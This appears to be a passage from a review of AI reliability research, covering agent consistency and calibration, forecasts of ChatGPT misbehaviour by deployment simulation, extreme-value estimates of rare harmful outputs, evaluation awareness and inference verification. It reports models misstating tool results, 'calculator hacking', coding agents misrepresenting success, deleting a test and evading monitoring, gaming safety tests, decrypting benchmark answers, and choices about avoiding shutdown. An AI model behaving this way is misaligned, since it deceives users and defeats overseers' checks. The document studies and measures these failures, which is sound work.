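Rabanser and colleagues specify five runs per task, but these figures fit three runs per task. An accuracy of 79.5 percent corresponds to 62 successes in 78 runs (three per task), whereas no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) gives that percentage. The consistency scores also exactly match three runs per task.

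Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest of the three models, is nearly as consistent as GPT-5.5 because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. Its figures imply that it failed every run of at least 16 of the 26 tasks. It also broke at least one rule, such as the requirement to check the customer's identity, in almost two thirds of tasks. Outcome consistency alone would show little difference between it and GPT-5.5.

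Outcome consistency scores can also miss changes between model versions. Toloka, a company that sells AI evaluations, ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on identical workflows with matching settings. GPT-5.6 reliably failed some tasks that GPT-5.5 had reliably solved, but both models would score perfectly for outcome consistency on those tasks.

Still, consistent failure has a practical advantage. Rabanser and colleagues compare two agents that each succeed 60 percent of the time. If one always fails the same 40 percent of tasks, its operator can find those tasks and send them to a person, whereas if the other fails at random, its operator has to check everything.

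Some models are much more consistent on some types of task than on others. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a combined consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA. The gap is smaller for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scores 0.78 on τ-bench and 0.75 on GAIA on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Most agents chose similar kinds of action in each run but varied the order.

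A deterministic server would remove only part of this variation. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their providers' defaults. Those models' scores therefore vary because of both ordinary sampling and rounding differences on the server. Agents on GAIA also use the live web, and the simulated customer in τ-bench may phrase its replies differently each time.

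The researchers also had to block several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including a file that contained them and websites that hosted copies. An agent that looks up the answer gets the question right on every run, so such leaks can raise consistency as well as accuracy.

### Self-rated confidence and outside forecasts

The Princeton researchers measure what they call predictability by asking the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task and comparing the rating with the result.

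Calibration measures whether the ratings are right on average. The researchers sort the tasks into groups with similar confidence and compute

1 − Σ (*n*/*N*) · |*success rate* − *average confidence*|

where the sum runs over the groups, *n* is the number of tasks in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose an agent is 90 percent confident on ten tasks and solves six, and 50 percent confident on ten others and solves five. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, which average 0.15, so the agent scores 0.85.

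Discrimination measures how well the agent can tell its successes from its failures. The score is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher rating. If two successes had ratings of 90 and 70 and two failures had 80 and 60, the success ranks higher in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. Random ratings score about 0.5.

An agent can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. If it solves 70 percent of tasks and gives a confidence rating of 70 every time, its calibration is perfect, but the ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest average accuracy on the tracker, at 80.0 percent, and a calibration of 0.80, but its discrimination is 0.54, barely better than chance.

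Rabanser and colleagues also report a Brier score, subtracted from 1 so that higher is better. This score can be used to compare an agent's ratings with the forecasts of an outsider who knows only the agent's overall success rate *q* and gives that probability for every task. The outsider would score 1 − *q*(1 − *q*).

| Model on τ-bench | Calibration | Discrimination | Agent's score for its own ratings | Outsider's score from the success rate alone |
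|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 0.720 | 0.844 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.567 | 0.695 | 0.761 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.329 | 0.411 | 0.380 | 0.837 |

GPT-5.5's ratings predict its results hardly better than its success rate does, and the other two agents' ratings do worse than their success rates. Claude 3 Haiku is badly overconfident, but an outsider who knows its success rate can predict its results quite well by expecting it to fail. The comparison slightly favours the outsider, because the success rates come from the same runs, while a real forecaster would have to estimate them from earlier tasks.

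The two kinds of prediction also serve different purposes. An agent gives its rating after finishing a task, when it may already have issued a refund. The rating can help a customer-service manager decide which cases to review, but not whether to give the agent the job. That decision requires a forecast made beforehand, and a new type of task may have no success rate to base one on.

### Bias and variance

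When a model gives varying answers, some of its errors come from the variation and some would remain without it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula:

*error* = *bias*² + *variance*

For numerical answers, error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the correct value. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct value, and variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their average.

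Suppose the correct refund is $100 and an agent calculates it three times with different seeds. The table shows two hypothetical agents, with errors in squared dollars.

| Refunds calculated | Bias² | Variance | Error of a single run, on average | Error after averaging the three | Expected error after fixing one of the seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110, $120, $130 | 400 | 67 | 467 | 400 | 467 |
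| $80, $100, $120 | 0 | 267 | 267 | 0 | 267 |

Averaging the answers removes the variance. This hardly helps the first agent, because all its answers are too high and their average is still $20 off. The second agent's average is exactly the right refund.

Fixing a seed also removes the variation, but it leaves the expected error the same and turns variance into bias. If the first agent's fixed seed gives $130, every customer with this case gets $30 too much. If the second agent's gives $80, the agent will always make a mistake that repeated runs would have exposed.

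Hägele and colleagues studied which kind of error dominates as tasks get harder. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tests covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. For each they calculated "error-incoherence", the share of the error that comes from variance. This share is 14 percent for the first refund agent and 100 percent for the second.

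The share rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions usually need longer reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain this. The researchers therefore split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer answers were considerably more incoherent but about equally accurate. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

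Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even when total error falls. If an improved version of the first refund agent had a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 50, its total error would fall from 467 to 150, while its incoherence would rise from 14 to 33 percent.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, repeating a run is a useful safeguard, because inconsistent answers are a warning sign and combining several answers reduces the error. An agent has to compare its answers before it acts, because actions such as paying a refund can't be averaged afterwards. Neither repetition nor determinism gives any warning of a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal.

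### Rewording the request

A reworded prompt is a different input, so fixing the seed does not ensure the same answer. Some of the variance that Hägele and colleagues measured comes from changes to the prompt, because in the science and general-knowledge tests they varied both the seed and the worked examples in the prompt between runs.

In a separate test of wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of a hurried customer, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Prompt robustness is the accuracy on these versions divided by the accuracy on the original, capped at 1. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 0.872, meaning its accuracy fell from 60.3 to about 52.6 percent. The drop was about six successes in 78 runs, so ordinary variation between runs may explain part of it.

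GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku both scored 1.000. For Haiku this means little, because it failed most tasks however the customer phrased them. Several models lost much more accuracy on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline agent can take only a few actions, so a slight misreading has limited effect, whereas an agent on the open web may start an entirely different search.

Small changes to an agent's tools can also affect its performance. When the researchers renamed data fields and changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", GPT-5.5 solved about 73 percent of the airline tasks instead of 79.5 percent. The models generally still performed well under such changes and simulated technical faults, and differed more in how they handled rephrased instructions.

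The paraphrases are not always equivalent to the originals. One sample question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a paraphrase of it names France and Paris, which solves part of the problem for the agent. Other paraphrases could make a task harder by leaving something out, so the scores partly reflect the quality of GPT-4o's rewriting.

A ratio of two averages can also hide changes to individual tasks. If rewording makes an agent fail four tasks it used to solve and solve four it used to fail, its prompt robustness is still 1. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, found this pattern when they changed settings instead of wording. They tested diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Accuracy on a test of everyday physical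 reasoning had a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points when they varied the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the answer. Yet in 6.6 percent of comparisons between two settings, the model got a question right under one and wrong under the other.

Bitwise reproducibility would make the effect of wording easier to measure. On an ordinary server, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 5 of the 26 airline tasks even when the instructions stayed the same, so a tester who sees a task fail after rewording can't be sure the rewording caused it. If the server, the tools and the simulated customer were all reproducible, only the rewording could have caused the failure. The tester would still need many wordings, and many seeds if customers use the model with sampling, to find out how often a customer's phrasing leads to a wrong refund.

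## Forecasting studies: predicting misbehaviour before release

Repeated runs measure how a model handles prompts a tester has chosen. OpenAI has also tried to forecast how often the models behind ChatGPT will misbehave after release, by giving each new model the conversations people had with its predecessor. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this method deployment simulation. Many of its forecasts were close, but one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted.

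### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Many safety tests use prompts that someone wrote or selected to provoke failures. Such prompts can reveal weaknesses, but a model that fails on 10 percent of them could have almost any failure rate in ordinary use. Deployment simulation starts from a random sample of ordinary use instead:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
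2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting that imitates the real product. If a user asked the old model about a rash, read its reply and then asked about a cream, the new model receives all of that and writes only the answer about the cream.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grading model checks every reply against a fixed list of misbehaviours. The share of replies that show each one is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze along with the grading instructions.
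5. After the release, the same grader checks real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine covered dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded temporary chats, chats with attached files, and any use by OpenAI's employees or through ChatGPT Enterprise, the API or the programming agent Codex. A hospital that uses the API therefore can't assume that the forecasts apply to its own requests.

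Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. OpenAI registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. Its researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers forecast in hindsight.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

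Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had already made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. The comparison with Challenging Prompts covers nine categories of harmful content across three releases. Where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 percent). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no failures from any model and so gave no direction. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

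The forecast rates also tracked the real ones, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs of category and release. This figure overstates how good the method is, because some misbehaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate strongly. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

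The table shows six of the 20 categories, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
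| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast implied that this behaviour would almost disappear, but its rate tripled.

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming unchanged rates. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score for a category is

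−[*r* ln *p* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the forecast share of replies and *r* the actual share, and lower is better. Because *r* multiplies the logarithm, mistakes about common misbehaviours weigh more. The forecast for false statements of fact was only 2.5 times too low, yet it cost more than the one for calculator hacking.

The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold. But those categories were picked after the outcome was known, and "no change" must be wrong in all of them. In the other nine categories, the simulation was closer in three.

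The evidence that it estimates rates better than Challenging Prompts is also modest. It did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat the result as confirmatory. The March 6 forecasts, the only ones OpenAI made before the release, did not do significantly better than either baseline.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had less testing. A search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times in that many conversations, with only a 0.5 percent chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The researchers can therefore rule out new behaviours more common than that, provided that the audit detects every behaviour that occurs at least ten times. One example supports this assumption: calculator hacking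 was new in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have caught it in a simulation of that release.

### Why calculator hacking was missed

A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 respond to conversation openings taken from its own deployment.

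Suppose GPT-5.4 misbehaves in a certain way 40 times per 100,000 replies in real use. Replaying its own conversations gives 20, and replaying GPT-5.2's older ones gives 30. The first replay uses the same model and conversations as real use, so its error, a factor of 2, comes from the simulated environment. Using the older conversations raises the result by a factor of 1.5, which partly cancels that error and leaves the forecast of 30 too low by a factor of 1.33.

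For GPT-5.4, the environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's own, and they have since fixed it. Chance can't explain the error, because the study had roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. In that many replies, the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 amounts to about three cases, while the real rate would have produced about 70.

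The choice of conversations also matters. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week for a single model than it did from one model to the next, though OpenAI also updated system prompts during those weeks. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Why sampled replies are enough

Deployment simulation can estimate how often a model will misbehave even if none of its replies would repeat. If the model misbehaves with probability *pᵢ* in conversation *i*, the expected number of cases is the sum of all the *pᵢ*. Sampling one reply per conversation and counting the cases of misbehaviour estimates that sum. A misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 should appear about 20 times in 200,000 replies, give or take 4.5. With 2 million replies it should appear about 200 times, give or take 14, so the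 relative error falls from 22 to 7 percent.

The researchers would still need those extra conversations if the server were bitwise deterministic. Replaying the same openings would give the same count, but the count would still vary with the random choice of openings. A deterministic server would also have reproduced the wrong figure for calculator hacking exactly. Greedy decoding could make the forecast worse if the product samples its answers, as the earlier example of two services with 1,000 prompts each showed.

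Determinism could still help engineers repair the simulation. If they had saved the seed and the tool results for a real reply, they could generate it again in the simulated product. On a bitwise reproducible system, the two texts should match if the simulation is accurate. If they didn't, engineers could start looking for the error at the first token that differed.

### Agents and public conversations

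Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, databases and websites. Letting an unreleased agent act on the real ones could cause the harm the forecast is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services.

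To measure realism, the researchers asked another model to pick the real last turn from a pair, one real and one simulated. The judge picked the simulated turn 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 percent when it had all four, which is about what guessing would produce. A better judge might still find differences. When GPT-5.4 reran its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real sessions, but this is an easier test than forecasting a new model's behaviour.

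Outsiders don't have ChatGPT's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They had newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. For the three releases that Williams and colleagues analysed, the WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts using OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9 percent of the time, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The method also detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the people in WildChat had never used that model.

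The public data are less useful for predicting misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in those six categories as in the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all the honesty-related categories, so the two figures probably use different averages. However, a separate statistical test also showed a clear gap between the two groups of categories.

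Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll point out that it could also mean that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failures.

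Outsiders have begun to measure how often coding agents misbehave in real use, and forecasts could be checked against these rates. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions, some from a public dataset. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. One agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then said it had converted the set.

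### Extrapolating to failures that no test has shown

A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Instead of water levels, they use each prompt's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. A prompt with a *p* of 0.001 may never produce a bad answer during testing, but it is still a warning sign if other prompts have a *p* of 0.00001.

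The method first converts each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For many kinds of distribution, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at the high end:

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* is negative. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Among *n* prompts, the highest score should be near the level that one prompt in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives

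*Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

The paper's formula has the wrong sign for *b*. Converting the score back to a probability shows that −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor every time *n* grows tenfold.

Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a *p* of at least 10⁻⁵, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 10⁻³. The exponent's magnitude falls from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. If the pattern continues, it will fall to 1.8 for one prompt in 10,000 and to 1.08 for one in 100,000.

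| Number of prompts | Highest *p* expected | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00001 | test |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.083 | forecast |

A developer who had seen no bad answers in testing would then expect at least one of 100,000 prompts to produce a bad answer about 8 percent of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but some misses were much larger, so the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were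 too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

For most of these tests, *p* was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a model can calculate in a single pass. Real answers can express the same instructions in many ways, so in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword that indicated harmful instructions. The forecasts of the highest *p* were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

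The longest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, while a popular service may receive billions of prompts a day. The method assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. It also fits a line to only ten data points.

Under greedy decoding, each prompt either fails or doesn't, which hides the probabilities this method depends on. The logits still contain those probabilities, which can help forecast how a greedy system will behave. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various system prompts and two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They counted a failure when the misaligned option had a probability above one half, which is exactly when greedy decoding would choose it. Even from tests in which no system prompt had failed, they could forecast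 the share that would fail with an average error of about a factor of 11. The simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

### Measuring a one-in-ten-thousand answer

Extreme-value forecasts need a good estimate of each *p*, and getting one by sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open-weight models, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times with sampling at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

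| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the increase may come from errors by the model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of perfectly safe requests would appear in the last column. Olmo's low figure suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for its answers.

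To avoid drawing 10,000 answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal calculations, which pushes it away from refusing. They sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

estimated *p* = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*) · *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

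*k* is the number of answers, *h*(*x*) is 1 if answer *x* is harmful and 0 if not, and *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities of *x* under the original and unsafe versions. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each occurrence then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers sampled from the unsafe version will be harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 0.0001. If the researchers had sampled the original 500 times instead, they would have had a 95 percent chance of never seeing the harmful answer.

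In tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. The experiments didn't include models that reason before they answer.

The estimates also varied widely with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the models being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from about 0.0001% to 19% for Phi-4 and from 0.02% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B. A tester who sent the original question once would almost certainly have recorded a refusal from both.

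One prompt is therefore a poor guide to the next, but a large set of prompts can still support a forecast. If a share *F* of prompts has a *p* below some danger level, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds it is 1 − *F*ⁿ. With *F* = 0.999 and 500 prompts, this is 39 percent. The researchers estimated *F* from 30 percent of their reworded requests and predicted the worst cases among the other 70 percent well. But the split was random, so nearly every request in the second group closely resembled one in the first, and forecasting entirely new requests would be harder.

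### When the model recognises the test

All these forecasts depend on external validity, the degree to which test results generalise to behaviour outside the test. If a model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave differently. Even a deterministic model could give the same well-behaved answers on every run of a test and still misbehave consistently in real use, because the inputs differ.

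Tests are often easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the records in each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations, apparently because of clues such as exam-style questions. In tests of misaligned behaviour, it mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. With simulated deployment, the rates on all their measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This is a strong argument for using real conversations, even though the forecasts were uneven.

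Later models have given more cause for concern. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and, in 43 percent of transcripts, connected signs of evaluation awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models had almost no evaluation awareness until recently but came close to American ones within a few months.

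In some experiments, models behaved better when they recognised a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

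*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, provides similar evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 percent of the others. Two other open-weight models showed a difference in the same direction. This doesn't prove that suspicion made the models more careful, because an obvious hazard might both look like a test and be easier to avoid. In one episode, the model reasoned that the right response to the test might be to refuse, then carried out the dangerous step anyway.

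Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found the opposite pattern in agents. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in tests and in similar real situations, where the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill may, for example, ignore a warning in order to finish the job. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models are more likely to comply with a request when they interpret a test as one of capabilities, which supports this explanation.

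Test results can therefore be better or worse than a model's behaviour in real use, and no single correction will fix them. To correct them, a tester would need to know how each model interpreted the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen instead recommend directly measuring the gap between tests and real use for each model, which OpenAI has started to do.

Evaluation awareness can also spoil tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is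 reliable in other settings.

### Predicting one answer or one score

A forecast of rates doesn't show whether a model's next answer will be right. The model's own confidence may not show this either. In the Princeton tests, agents' confidence ratings were hardly better than their overall success rates at indicating whether a given answer was right, and often worse. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said about their own behaviour with how they behaved on nine public evaluations, and concluded that their self-descriptions are generic. Asking a model about itself may therefore reveal little about how it differs from other models. The study ran the models at low reasoning effort and could not rule out that some of them had recognised the tests.

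A separate predictor can learn from the graded answers of many models instead. One established method, item response theory, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *d*. In its simplest form, it predicts a correct answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(*d* − θ)). A model with an ability of 1 would have a 73 percent chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, and a 27 percent chance on one of difficulty 2. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes earlier work that used this theory to cut six benchmarks to 3 percent of their questions while preserving the overall conclusions. The method needs a difficulty for each question, which a new customer request doesn't have.

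Whole benchmark scores are easier to predict because strong models tend to do well on many tests at once. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill less than a quarter of the possible combinations. Their program, BenchPress, fills in the rest by giving each model two numbers, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and each benchmark two numbers, *v*₁ and *v*₂. In essence, it predicts a score *s* between 0 and 1 from

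ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

If a model has the numbers 1.2 and 0.5 and a benchmark has 1 and −0.4, the sum of the paired products is 1.0 and the predicted score is 73 percent.

BenchPress predicted a model's other benchmark scores from five well-chosen ones, with a median error of 3.93 percentage points. In a stricter test on 27 models, it used only data from before each model's release, plus five of that model's own scores, and the median error was 4.83 points. This could save a developer a lot of money on routine testing. But a predicted score can't show which questions a model gets wrong, and none of the benchmarks measures how often a model will mislead its users in real conversations.

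Bitwise determinism would improve these predictions only slightly. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, random variation between runs can move a benchmark score by 1 to 3 points, while changing the testing software can move it by more than 5. A deterministic server would remove the random variation, but two laboratories with different testing software would still publish different scores for the same model.

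## Inference verification: checking that the promised model produced the output

The results of safety tests and forecasts apply to a customer only if the model that answers is the one the developer tested, and the customer sees only text. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a provider could quietly save money by answering with a smaller model when its servers are busy, storing the weights in fewer bits, skipping some layers, dropping the early part of a long conversation, or returning an old answer to a similar question. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) mentions "fairwashing", in which a company misleads an auditor by running an unbiased model during the audit and a biased one for its users.

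If the provider and verifier use batch-invariant kernels and identical setups, the verifier can rerun the request and look for a mismatch. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that providers use several types of GPU and often write their own kernels, so an honest provider's output may not match a rerun. The researchers designed two checks that allow for rounding noise.

### Replaying an answer with the same seed

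The first, Token-DiFR, uses only the seed and the text:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on a specification, including the seed for each request. The provider saves the prompt and the answer.
2. The verifier puts the prompt and the whole answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which gives the logits at every position. This is three to five times as fast as generating the answer. Because the copy works from the provider's own tokens, one mismatch does not disturb the positions after it.
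3. At each position, the verifier uses the seed to recreate the random numbers, adds them to the logits and finds the token with the largest total *zᵢ* + *T*·*gᵢ*.
4. The score for that position is the largest total minus the total for the provider's token. It is zero if the two tokens are the same. The verifier caps very large scores so that one token can't dominate.
5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

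Suppose the refund model from earlier has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "approve", "deny" and "escalate", the temperature is 1, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.1, 1.3 and 0.4. The totals are 2.1, 2.3 and 0.4, so the verifier expects "deny". The score is 0 if the provider's answer has "deny", 0.2 if it has "approve", and 1.9 if it has "escalate". Rounding could produce a score of 0.002 but would almost never produce one of 1.9.

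Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts. When the provider was honest, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The researchers then deliberately introduced faults and measured how well the scores separated faulty batches of tokens from honest ones. They used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check.

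| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Key-value cache stored in 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

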